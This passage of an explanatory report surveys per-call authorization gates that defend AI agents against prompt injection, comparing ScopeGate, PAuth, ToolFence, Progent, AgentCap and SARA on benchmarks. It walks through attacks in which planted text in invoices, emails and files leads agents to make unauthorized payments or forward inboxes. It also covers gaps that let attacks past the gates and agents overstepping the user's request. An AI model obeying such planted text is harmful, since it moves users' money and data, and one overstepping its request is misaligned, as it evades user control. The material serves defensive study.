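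Delattre and colleagues found that CAGE and CaMeL each blocked a case that the other allowed. CAGE reads only the structured record, so planted text can't change its decision, though the text can still change what the agent proposes. The certificate doesn't cover the choice of tool, a sequence of individually acceptable actions, or compromised sources. If the real risk score is 0.90 and an attacker who controls the scoring service returns 0.10, adding the permitted error gives 0.20. CAGE approves the transaction because 0.20 is below both limits. To catch the false score, the company would have to compare it with one from a source the attacker doesn't control.

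## Who decides what each call may do?

An authorization gate checks each call against a policy that someone has to write. Suppose the finance assistant's own model writes it, and a poisoned invoice contains a false notice that a supplier has changed banks. The model proposes a payment to the new account and adds the account to the list of approved payees. The gate finds the account on the list and lets the payment through.

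Mellafe Zuvic calls such a design circular, because the text that corrupts the call can also corrupt the policy. To avoid this, an operator can write the rules in advance, software can derive them from the user's request, or the user can approve calls as they come up. The organization can also decide what to allow by combining what it knows about the person, the task and the data.

### Can an operator write the rules in advance?

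ScopeGate takes the strictest position. No part of its policy may come from a model's output at any stage, even indirectly, and the policy stays fixed for the whole conversation. An operator who asked a chatbot to compile the approved accounts from old emails would break this rule, even if the chatbot did so months before the agent started. Without the rule, a false account in one of those emails could end up on the list, where it would look as trustworthy as the rest.

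When the operator sets fixed rules, planted text can't change them and an auditor can read them. But the operator doesn't know what the user wants today. A company might limit each payment to $500. As Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond OAuth*, that limit still allows a $499 payment when the user asked the agent to pay $100. A lower limit would block another user who needs to pay $400. Fixed rules therefore work well as outer limits or for an agent that does one narrow job, but much less well for an assistant that takes any request.

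### Can the user's request set the limits?

An attacker who poisons tool results normally can't alter the user's request. A model that reads the request but no tool results can therefore write a policy for the current task without the circularity. This still breaks Mellafe Zuvic's rule, but much of the reason for the rule no longer applies.

In PAuth, a system by Sharma and colleagues, each service works out for itself which calls the user's request implies. In their example, a user asks an agent to check the balance of a Citi credit card and, if it is over $1,000, to pay a quarter of the balance from a Chase bank account.

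1. The user signs the request, so the agent can't alter it, and both banks receive a copy.
2. At Chase, a language model with no access to outside data translates the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. If the program breaks the restrictions, the model gets up to two more attempts. After that, Chase authorizes nothing without asking the user.
3. Ordinary software extracts the part of the program that determines the payment, which the paper calls a slice. It requires a Citi balance above $1,000 and permits a transfer of balance ÷ 4 from the user's Chase account to the Citi card.
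4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope", which also records the call that produced the number.
5. The agent proposes to pay Citi $300 and passes on the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, calculates 1,200 ÷ 4 = 300, and makes the payment.

If planted text leads the agent to propose paying $301, or paying someone called John, the call doesn't match the slice and Chase asks the user about that exact payment. An ordinary scope couldn't express this permission, because nobody knows how much a quarter of the balance will be when the user grants the permission.

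Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most adapted from AgentDojo, and 634 calls altered to use the wrong amount, recipient or tool, or to skip a condition. PAuth let all 100 tasks run without asking the user anything and referred all 634 altered calls to the user. But the researchers had first rewritten the tasks to include any missing details. With the original wording, only 71 ran without questions. One of the others asked the agent to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels", and no server can determine which channels those are.

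An agent can look up such details itself and submit a more precise request, with the additions highlighted for the user to confirm. For example, it could replace "the third address in my contacts file" with the address it found there. If an attacker has edited the file, the request now contains the attacker's address, and the user's review is the only protection left. The paper explicitly assumes that users review every task carefully.

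PAuth has two other drawbacks. Every connected service receives the full text of the request, including parts that don't concern it. The published rules also don't limit the number of calls, so a second $300 payment would apparently match them too.

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, put the gate beside the agent, so the banks don't have to change anything. Suppose the user asks to pay $100 to a company called BillPay. An isolated model reads only the request and a reviewed list of the tools and their arguments. It never sees the descriptions that tool providers write, which keeps out poisoned ones. It then writes this permission:

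| Part of the permission | Value |
|---|---|
| Tool | send_money |
| Effect | Financial |
| Recipient | BillPay, exactly as in the request |
| Amount | $100, exactly as in the request |
| Number of uses | 1 |

A monitor that uses no language model checks each call against the permission. It refuses a payment to Mallory because the recipient is wrong, and a second payment to BillPay because the agent has already used the permission. If the user had asked the agent to pay whoever a certain bill names, the permission would require the recipient to come from a specified field of that bill, and the agent would need to have read the bill in the same session. The model can also let the agent choose the values of harmless arguments.

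In one set of tests, the most fine-grained version of these permissions let through five of 285 unauthorized proposals. All five came from a single task in which the user's request itself gave the attacker's account as the new landlord's. If someone has already deceived the user, a policy derived from the user's request will contain the same false information.

### What if the task needs more permission halfway through?

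A request such as "deal with the invoices in my inbox" is too vague for a complete policy, so ToolFence can add permissions during the task. Li and colleagues tested ToolFence without this feature on Agent Security Bench (ASB), a collection of attacks on agents. The share of tasks that Llama 3.3 70B completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, which was lower than with no defense. But if the policy can grow after the agent has read tool results, the circularity can return.

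*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets a model propose changes to the policy but not decide whether they take effect. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes sending a summary of recent mail over Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading mail, looking up the user's Slack name and sending Slack messages.

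An SMT solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic, then compares the two policies. The change takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

where A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy allows and A(P′) the set that the proposed one would allow. The three new tools fail this test, so the change needs approval. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting messages to that name. This passes, because it only removes permissions.

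One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to eve@evil.com. Even if the model follows it and proposes adding the email-sending tool, the solver detects that this would expand the agent's permissions, and the approver can refuse.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, a 2026 paper that reviews Progent, warns that adversarial tool results could lead the model to relax the policy. The solver largely answers this, since a misled model can no longer widen the policy by itself. But the solver can't tell a wanted expansion from an unwanted one. The to-do list and the instruction to forward the inbox both arrived by email, and both require new tools. Shi and colleagues let the operator choose what to do with expansions:

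- If the system denies them all, the user's to-do list remains undone.
- If it approves them all, Eve gets the inbox.
- If it asks a person, the result depends on whether that person notices the difference.

Only 6% of policy updates in their AgentDojo tests needed approval, which is few enough that a person might actually read them.

ToolFence can instead give the decision to a second, isolated model, which receives the proposed call with its exact arguments. If this reviewer approves the call, the agent must propose it again and the monitor must recheck it. No human has to be available to make the decision, but the attacker can still influence the proposal that the reviewer receives.

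AgentLAB, a benchmark of long attacks, spreads instructions over several records so that the harmful step looks necessary to the task. Its attacks succeeded against ToolFence in 20.1% to 38.3% of trials, depending on the agent's model. No other defense in the comparison did better, but Li and colleagues say the review can grant overly broad permissions when an attack makes them seem necessary.

### Do people read what they approve?

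The user knows what they meant, while an operator or a bank can only infer it. A fixed policy would refuse a payment to a new landlord's account, but a tenant who has just moved can confirm the account in seconds, as long as they look at the account number.

The most direct evidence that people often approve permission prompts without checking them comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of this coding agent approved 97% of its permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it showed them. The approval rate alone is weak evidence, because most of the commands were probably safe. Stronger evidence comes from a controlled study that gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and swapped a clearly dangerous command into one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after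 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic classifier. These are reasons to doubt the exact figures, but real users would have to be several times as careful as the testers before the prompts offered much protection. Fatigue doesn't affect the classifier, but it is still a model making probabilistic judgments, and it missed 11% of the same dangerous commands.

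Many people also turn the prompts off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and identified user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt didn't explain what would happen to the files; some reports involved both. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes everything in the script.

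An obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget. A reviewer can read five requests carefully, but by the three-hundredth harmless one is likely to keep clicking "Approve" and may approve an attack too.

An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) suggests that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Some participants had to approve each action individually, and some relied on a model's review. Others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private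 information.

The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But the share of unrequested actions that participants blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower with rules than with individual approval. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they usually said yes. They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules.

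Yan's agent overstepped without an attacker, and 18 prompts is far fewer than a coding agent produces in a working day. The experiment therefore doesn't refute approval fatigue, but it does show that a standing rule prevents little if people use it mainly to postpone the decision.

Better prompts might help more. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing whether the user could undo an action, and asking for stronger confirmation when they couldn't. But *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the action itself may not contain the information needed to judge it. In the Gemini attack, for example, a prompt would also have had to show who could see the new calendar event.

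### What can the organization add?

An employer knows what job a person does, what they are working on and how sensitive each document is. It can use this knowledge to set limits before the agent starts. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, proposes such a system for the internet company Cloudflare. Someone first writes a template for each kind of task. When a task starts, the system calculates the most that the agent may do:

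ceiling = T ∩ U ∩ S ∩ R

where T is what the template allows, U what the person or system that started the task may do, S what the agent service may do, and R what the organization and the data's owners permit. Nothing can raise this ceiling during the task, but a mechanism called the Trust Ratchet can lower it.

In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers every night and posts a summary to the finance team. At first it is also allowed to open a support case with the processor. The report is protected data, so the system removes that permission before it gives the report to the model. The agent then reads a planted memo in one ledger, with instructions to attach the full account history to a support case. The system would have allowed a support case before the model received the report, but it now refuses the call, and it doesn't have to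 recognize the memo as an attack to do so.

Templates make the agent less flexible. If it finds a real discrepancy and needs to contact the processor, someone has to authorize a new task. Templates also need maintenance, and Silverlock suggests using the agent's activity log for this. A permission that many successful runs never used may be unnecessary, while repeated refusals may mean that the template is too narrow. But an attacker could provoke the same refusal every night until the refused action looks like a legitimate need. A policy owner therefore has to approve each change, and changes apply only to later tasks.

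Google's approach leaves more to AI. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) combines fixed minimum rules with a reasoning engine that considers who is asking, what they are working on and how they have behaved recently. In its example, an agent called SalesGenie has permission to read sales reports but tries to open a confidential strategy document. The employee who prompted it handles financial services accounts in the Northeast, and the policy requires a relevant work assignment for a document this sensitive. The employee must confirm that they intended the request, then get approval from the team that owns the document.

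This can catch misuse that no template covers. But AI also prepares some of the facts behind the decision, using personnel records, project data and the documents themselves. An attacker who could edit one of those sources might make a false work assignment look real, which would bring back the circularity in a less obvious place. The fixed rules should limit the damage. Google's *Going Beyond Zero* reports that early internal prototypes and deployments improved the detection of access abuse, but this is the company's own account of its system. Silverlock presents a reference architecture but no test results.

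Shared agents are harder still. Suppose Alice may see revenue figures but Bob may not. If an agent summarizes a discussion using Alice's data and Bob then asks about it, the agent can leak the figures without making any forbidden call. Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that solves this end to end.

### Why keep a record of the task?

Even good decisions about individual calls can fail to account for the task those calls belong to. McGuinness's *Least-Privilege MCP Tool Calls Need a Mission* (2026) describes an agent that prepares a board packet for the third quarter. It reads figures from a finance server, creates a document on another server and notifies a reviewer through a third. The user approved one task, but each server receives only its own call. The user may therefore have to approve the task in three parts, which an auditor later has to match by timestamp.

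McGuinness proposes a shared record called a Mission, which contains the goal, the limits and an expiry date. Tokens and decisions on all three servers refer to this record, and each server still applies its own rules. Reading third-quarter figures falls within the Mission, so the task needs no new approval. If the agent wants figures from another quarter, the user sees a request to expand the board-packet task instead of an isolated question about a database.

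This would give servers some of the context they lack under MCP today, but a careless organization could also use it to grant too much authority. McGuinness warns that bundling private data, untrusted web pages and permission to send messages into one Mission does not reduce the risk. The servers still have to evaluate those permissions separately. The design is only a proposal, and it helps only on servers that adopt it.

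### Which calls need a fresh decision?

Complete mediation requires a check on every call, but many of those checks can reuse an earlier decision. For example, ToolFence lets a limited number of local reads through without a new review if they have no side effects, a reviewer has approved that kind of read before, and every argument comes from the user. When Li and colleagues removed this shortcut in their ASB tests, model reviews per task rose from 0.9 to 1.6, while the attack success rate stayed at 5.1%.

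A standing permission to read everything would be a mistake, though. In the GitHub attack, the agent had to read the private repositories before it could publish anything from them. Opening a web page can also send data out, because an attacker can have the agent put a secret in the address. ToolFence therefore gives no automatic approval to an address that came from a tool result. For the finance assistant, a sensible division might be:

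| Proposed call | How to decide |
|---|---|
| Read the two ledgers that tonight's task needs | Standing permission that ends with the task |
| Open a web address found in an invoice | New check of the address |
| Pay a known supplier the amount the user stated | Automatic check against the request |
| Read the company's confidential strategy | Approval from the team that owns it |
| Pay an account that appears only in an invoice | Approval from a person who can see the account and its source |

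Whether a person should approve a call depends on whether it reads or writes, how much harm it could do, and whether anyone could undo it. Saving a draft in the user's own folder is a write, but it rarely needs approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, even though its classifier caught far more dangerous commands than its testers did. The same caution makes sense for a payment to a new account. An employee may well phone the supplier to check if such requests come once a week, but probably won't if 50 come every day.

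## How much harm does per-call authority prevent?

In tests with simulated bank accounts, mailboxes and files, gates that check each call have stopped most of the harmful actions that agents otherwise carried out, and in several tests all of them. The gates also made agents fail some ordinary tasks. Nearly all of these results come from researchers testing their own gate, often with a policy they had written, so the results are better evidence of what a gate can do under good conditions than of what it would do for a busy company.

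### What happens if only the permission changes?

Language models don't respond the same way every time, which makes permissions hard to compare. If an agent with a broad token happens to propose a deletion, and the same agent with a narrow token happens to propose a read, the narrow token looks better even though it did nothing. Hagverdiyev removes this element of luck with a method called paired replay. With report.txt, it works like this:

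1. The model asks to read report.txt, and the service returns the text, including the planted instruction.
2. The model makes its next request, for example file.delete on report.txt. The test software freezes this request, with its action, resource and arguments.
3. The software submits the frozen request under four different permissions and restores the service to the same state before each attempt.
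4. If the service refuses, the model sees the refusal and gets one more decision.

One of the four permissions is a broad token, which is tied to the task but doesn't limit actions or resources. The other three use the same list of permitted actions and resources. The first is a scoped token that contains the list. The second, the DPoP version, also ties the token to the assistant's private key. The third sends the decision to Open Policy Agent (OPA), a separate program that evaluates policies.

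Hagverdiyev tested this on 128 handwritten scenarios, split equally among files, calendars, email and payments. Five small models, with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, ran each scenario ten times on a local computer. The harm rate in the table is the share of valid decisions, made after reading the planted text, that led the service to do something outside the user's task.

| Model | Requests outside the task | Carried out with the broad token | Harm rate, broad token | Harm rate, each scoped version |
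|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 636 | 454 | 35.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 522 | 484 | 37.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 629 | 465 | 36.7% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 154 | 133 | 10.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 113 | 113 | 8.9% | 0% |

In total, the models made 2,054 requests outside the task. The service carried out 1,649 of them with the broad token and none with the scoped versions. Narrow permission stopped the requests from being carried out but left the models just as compromised, because they chose what to request before the software applied any of the four permissions.

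Of the 2,054 requests, 1,649 succeeded with the broad token and 405 failed. In one of the failures, the model asked for a calendar called "project-1" that didn't exist. The scoped versions refused these 405 requests too, but those refusals shouldn't count as prevented harm, because the requests would have failed anyway.

The zeros are not very surprising, because the same list determines which requests count as outside the task and which the scoped service refuses. If the code works, none can get through, and Hagverdiyev acknowledges that the zero was to be expected for this reason. The broad-token results are more informative, because they show that about 80% of the bad requests would have succeeded. The scoped service also refused none of the 2,463 tool requests that were within the task, though this depended on a person having written the right list for each scenario.

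DPoP added no measured protection because the list had already reduced harmful execution to zero and none of these scenarios involved a stolen token. In separate checks, DPoP did reject a reused proof and a stolen token used without its key.

After a refusal, the models usually continued safely, meaning that they either made a permitted request that succeeded or made no further request. Qwen3 did so in all 113 cases, but Mistral did so in only 83 of 154 with the scoped token. Hagverdiyev didn't check whether the user got a correct answer, so a model that gave up could count as a success.

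### Do standard benchmarks show the same thing?

Most of these researchers use the AgentDojo benchmark, which simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the chat service Slack. Each test combines a legitimate task with an attacker's goal. For instance, the user may want a summary of unread emails while the attacker wants the user's calendar. The planted text appears where outsiders' text naturally would, such as in the body of an email.

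After the agent finishes, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts to see whether the money moved or the email went out. These checks give an attack success rate (the share of attack trials in which the attacker's goal is met) and a utility score (the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes). The original paper, *AgentDojo* (2024), describes 97 tasks and 629 attack cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations.

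InjecAgent, also from 2024, has 1,054 attack cases built from 17 tools that users need and 62 that attackers want the agent to use. Its attacks either harm the user directly or steal data.

Hagverdiyev repeated the comparison on six AgentDojo tasks, using the smallest of the five models and attack text written for the purpose. The attack met its goal in 11 of 24 runs with a broad token and in none of 24 with a scoped one. This result agrees with the main experiment but adds little support to it. The agent completed the user's task in only five of the broad-token runs and six of the scoped-token runs, and in only nine of 24 runs without an attack. Many runs ended because the model produced malformed calls, and in about a third of the attacked runs it never reached the planted text. Each set of 24 runs also repeats the same six tasks.

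Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap, which issues a token for each approved call, on both full benchmarks. They also used more capable models.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | Utility lost when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
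| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 5.9 points |

These are large reductions. Under per-call authority, agents completed three fewer of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks with GPT-4o and seven fewer with GPT-5.4. Utility during attacks hardly changed on AgentDojo, but on InjecAgent it fell by about 12 points with GPT-4o and eight with GPT-5.4.

The zeros with GPT-5.4 are probably due in part to the model. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote one policy for each AgentDojo domain and froze it before the tests. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o used gaps in those policies, such as an unprotected argument. The gaps were presumably still there for GPT-5.4, but no attack got through them. Better attacks, or the same attacks on a different model, might have succeeded.

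### Does a defense do as well when someone else tests it?

Two outside groups have tested Progent, in which a language model writes a policy for each task. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that it let more attacks through and completed fewer tasks than AgentCap. With GPT-4o and no attack, utility was 68.04% with Progent and 78.35% with AgentCap. Progent's policies often allowed only the argument values that the model had anticipated, so they blocked legitimate calls that used other values.

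*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), which describes a system that compiles a company's written policy into fixed rules for a gate, reports a similar experience with Progent. According to the paper, Progent's developers had reported that model-written policies cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% and lowered utility by about three points. When Yu and colleagues ran Progent on the banking tasks, attack success fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, and utility without an attack fell by 16.7 points.

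Twelve of the 16 attacks that still succeeded came from two tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to pay a bill "like last month". The request doesn't name an account, so a policy derived from it can't restrict the payment to the right one.

Both groups were promoting a rival system, and Yu and colleagues used a fairly small open model, Gemma 4 26B, both to write Progent's policies and to run the agent. A stronger model might have written better policies. Still, Progent reduced performance by three points in its developers' tests and by more than 16 in another group's. That gap is a good reason to be careful with the AgentCap figures, which no other work discussed here has reproduced.

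SARA, which also uses language models to judge what the user authorized, had even lower attack success in its developers' tests. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* reports 3,528 attack trials on AgentDojo and 5,202 on AgentDyn.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without SARA | Attack success with SARA | Utility without an attack, before and after SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 15.79% | 0.06% | 72.46% → 66.67% |
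| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 16.07% | 0.17% | 65.01% → 56.03% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 33.28% | 0.62% | 87.68% → 81.16% |
| AgentDyn, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 30.91% | 0.63% | 78.96% → 67.14% |

With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, 0.06% is about two attacks out of 3,528. SARA increased utility under attack in all four settings, in one of them from 57.43% to 77.27%. An agent that has started following the attacker's instructions often neglects the user's task, and a refusal can return it to that task.

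An attack success rate can also be low because the agent is too unreliable to complete either the user's task or the attacker's. Without any defense, attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded only 4.02% of the time on AgentDojo, much less often than attacks on GPT-4o-mini. But between 19% and 35% of Llama's tool calls failed in these tests, and many runs ended before the attack could do anything.

Mellafe Zuvic's tests of ScopeGate are much smaller and mostly concern the gate itself. ScopeGate refused all 48 handwritten attempts to bypass it, which included misspelled tool names, disguised account numbers and strange amounts. In a payment scenario, Latam-GPT proposed an unauthorized payout in ten of ten trials, and ScopeGate refused all ten. It also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate check with two other models. These are sensible tests of whether the code works as intended, but ten legitimate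 calls are too few to show much about how often ScopeGate would wrongly refuse a merchant's calls.

### Which limits stop the attacks?

Limits on a credential's lifetime and number of uses are easy to adopt, but they aren't enough to stop malicious calls. In a controlled scenario, those two limits alone let eight calls through, including malicious ones. AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls in the same scenario and let the agent finish the legitimate work.

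For ToolFence, Li and colleagues collected 285 unauthorized calls and 227 legitimate ones, then added one kind of limit at a time. The table shows the share of unauthorized calls that still got through.

| What the permission specifies | AgentDojo banking | Agent Security Bench |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| The tool and the source of its arguments | 84.5% | 79.6% |
| The same, plus the stage of the task | 45.2% | 39.8% |
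| The same, plus the number of uses | 6.0% | 0% |

All 227 legitimate calls passed at every level. A permission that only names the tool is clearly weak, but the table can't show which of the other limits matters most in practice, because the percentages depend on the mixture of calls in the collection. That mixture included wrong-stage calls and repeated calls that Li and colleagues had added, and the last two limits stopped 113 calls each.

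Their test of the complete system is better evidence about arguments. On Agent Security Bench with Llama 3.3 70B, ToolFence reduced attack success from 45.4% to 5.1%. When Li and colleagues removed only its argument checks, attack success rose to 24.0%, and the agent completed just 0.7 percentage points more of the users' tasks. The SARA paper reports the same pattern. When SARA could no longer reject a call because of its arguments, attack success on AgentDojo rose from 0.06% to 2.49%, and utility without an attack rose by 2.5 points. Checking arguments therefore stops many attacks that other limits miss, with relatively little loss of utility.

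A check that runs at the right point can still do little to stop attacks if it applies the wrong test. The SARA paper compared two other systems that intervene just before a tool runs. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, ClawGuard reduced attack success from 15.79% to 4.54%, but AIRGuard reduced it only to 13.32%. Like the Progent results, these were reported by a competitor. Even so, a company buying a product described as per-call authorization should ask what it checks.

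### What does a gate cost the user?

A gate causes the most trouble when the user's task depends on information the agent has to look up. In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent has to pay a bill stored in a file, and the recipient's account number appears only in that file. Yu and colleagues' gate permits payments only to accounts that the user named or paid before. It therefore blocked payment to the attacker's account but also to the real one, so the bill remained unpaid.

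When there was no attack, this gate reduced utility across all the banking tasks from 79.2% to 70.8%. The estimate is very rough because there were only 16 different tasks. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 20.8 points to a gain of 2.1 points.

In the SARA paper's tests, CaMeL, a stricter design that plans the whole task before reading untrusted text, had lower attack success than SARA in three of the four settings. But it lost between 16 and 40 points of utility when there was no attack, compared with 6 to 12 for SARA. Users whose agents do a few predictable jobs are the most likely to accept such a loss.

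A badly written rule can do more damage than a strict design. Yu and colleagues tested an early set of rules on recorded conversations from a simulated telephone company before using it. They found that one rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests the agent had sent in conversations it completed successfully. Any company with records of its agent's work could run the same kind of test.

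Delay is much less of a problem when the gate uses fixed rules. AgentCap's checks take a fraction of a millisecond, and Yu and colleagues' gate needed about three microseconds per decision.

Hagverdiyev instead timed the whole request to the service, on one computer. The median was about two milliseconds with the broad and scoped tokens, while OPA took 14 to 24 milliseconds, depending on the model. DPoP appeared fastest, at 1.3 to 1.8 milliseconds, but only because the service checked the list before verifying the proof and could refuse many requests early. These figures exclude the time to issue a credential.

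Checks by a language model add far more delay than rules do. Yu and colleagues built a version of a defense in which a model reads the conversation before each call that changes something. Simulated conversations averaged 37.1 seconds with that defense and 21.3 seconds with their rule-based gate. ToolFence combines rules with occasional model reviews. In 200 AgentDojo cases, tasks took 1.63 times as long with ToolFence as with no defense, and 12.95 times as long with CaMeL. In a separate test of ToolFence, asking a model about every call took twice as long as the combined design and let slightly more attacks through (7.0% compared with 5.1%).

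None of these measurements includes the time a person spends writing a policy or answering questions, which will probably be the largest burden for many companies.

### How far can the results be trusted?

The people who wrote the policies usually knew what the tasks would be. Hagverdiyev supplied the correct permissions for each scenario. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote their policies from the descriptions of AgentDojo's tools and user tasks. They didn't change the policies after seeing the results or include rules that matched particular attack texts. That was a fair procedure, but a company's security team doesn't get a complete list of requests in advance. Its policies will tend to be broader than the benchmark ones and let more attacks through, or they will block more legitimate work.

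AgentCap's results also come from a single run in each setting, which matters for the smaller differences. A loss of three tasks in 97 might have been one task or six in another run. But variation between runs can hardly explain a fall in attack success from 45.63% to 5.09% over hundreds of cases.

A more serious weakness is that most of the attacks were not designed to defeat the gate. *AgentDojo* calls its own attacks relatively simple. The SARA paper used four fixed wordings for each attack, such as one that pretends to be a system message. These may fool a model, but they aren't designed to find an argument that the policy leaves unprotected.

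ToolFence's protection depends on the attack, so results from one benchmark can overstate it. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against ToolFence with any of four models. On AgentLAB, where an automated attacker refines its text beforehand, 29.4% of attacks succeeded with Qwen3-max and 38.3% with Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 76.3% and 82.1% without a defense. ToolFence cut the success rate by more than half with both models.

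Two groups did let the attacker adapt. Mellafe Zuvic gave another model, GLM-5.2, the reason for every refusal and let it try 40 times to get past ScopeGate. It proposed 29 unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate refused them all. Yu and colleagues also tested what they call an adaptive attack, and their gate again stopped every payment to the attacker. But without a gate, this attack succeeded less often than the standard one (34.7% versus 46.5%), so it was not a much harder test.

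The choice of models probably makes gates look more useful than they would be with the best agents of 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, Hagverdiyev's five models are small, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao turned off GPT-5.4's reasoning. Hagverdiyev also tested two recent commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3. Neither proposed anything outside the task in 487 valid decisions after reading planted text, so the gate had nothing to stop.

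A gate can't prevent more harm than the agent would otherwise cause. In Hagverdiyev's scenarios, a perfect gate would prevent about 378 harmful actions per 1,000 decisions by Llama 3.1 8B. If attackers succeed in 0.2% of single attempts, as they did against Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's published results, a perfect gate would prevent at most two harmful actions per 1,000 attempts. A gate could still be well worth having for an agent that makes payments, since attackers can try many times. The case for a gate is much stronger when the agent uses a cheaper model.

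### Do the studies count the same things as harm?

Studies count harm differently, which can change the result. If planted text leads an agent to open a payroll file it doesn't need, Hagverdiyev counts this as harmful execution even if the agent sends the contents nowhere. The SARA paper counts such a read as a successful attack only if it also causes an unauthorized external effect, such as an email to the attacker.

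Suppose the agent proposes a payment to the attacker and the gate refuses it. AgentDojo counts this as a failed attack because no money moved. Mellafe Zuvic's benchmark of models counts it as a successful attack because it measures what the model attempts. Both definitions are reasonable for their purpose, but because they differ, subtracting one rate from the other doesn't measure the benefit of a gate.

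Even AgentDojo's definition can leave out money that leaves the user's account. In Yu and colleagues' banking tests, the benchmark counted no successful attacks in 288 trials with the gate. In eight of these trials, however, the agent responded to the planted text by paying someone the user had paid before, usually someone with whom the user had recently shared a pizza. The gate allowed these payments because the recipients were known, and the benchmark didn't count them because the attacker received nothing.

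The sums in those eight trials totaled only $710. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the same thing happened in 11 of 140 trials and cost the simulated user $41,250. Four payments made up $40,000 of that, all during a task in which the user had only asked a question. Yu and colleagues report these payments, but the headline rate doesn't include them.

### Why isn't zero in a test zero risk?

As with Claude Opus 5's 129 browser scenarios, a test without failures may simply have been too short to find one. If n independent attempts all fail to get past a gate, the upper limit at 95% confidence on the chance p that an attempt succeeds is:

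p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the 29 refused attempts in ScopeGate's adaptive test, the limit is 9.8%. The test is therefore consistent with a gate that never fails and with one that lets nearly one attempt in ten through. The same formula gives these limits for other zeros:

| Test | Failures observed | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate calls that ScopeGate refused | 0 of 10 | 25.9% |
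| Unauthorized calls that ScopeGate allowed in the adaptive test | 0 of 29 | 9.8% |
| Successful attacks in Yu and colleagues' standard banking test | 0 of 288 | 1.0% |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-5.4 with AgentCap | 0 of 949 | 0.3% |

Even these limits are too optimistic if the attempts resemble one another. AgentDojo's 949 cases reuse the same 97 tasks and a limited set of attacker goals, so they contain much less information than 949 unrelated attacks would. ScopeGate's attacker learned from each refusal, so its attempts weren't independent either.

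Repeating a test is especially uninformative when the gate is made of fixed rules. If the gate refuses a payment to acct_ATTACKER_999 once, it will refuse the same call every time under the same policy. A refusal rate calculated from the calls someone thought of can't show whether the rules fail to cover some other call. For example, ScopeGate's early prototype would have refused every ordinary amount above its ceiling, but its money check would still have accepted NaN.

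## What harm can still occur when every call is checked?

A gate can work as intended and still fail to protect the user. It controls only which calls run, so it can't control what the agent tells the user. It may allow several calls that are harmless individually but harmful together, or approve a call just before the reason for approving it stops being valid. Some tools also accept a whole program as an argument, which makes it hard to know what a permitted call will do.

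### Can an attack succeed without a forbidden call?

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare three hotels, and a planted review leads it to recommend the worst one. The agent only reads pages and writes an answer, so every call it makes passes the check. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o with AgentCap aimed only at the agent's answer. The others exploited gaps in the policy, which left some arguments unprotected and some fields unlabeled. The paper doesn't report how many attacks were in each group, so it's unclear how many a better policy would have prevented.

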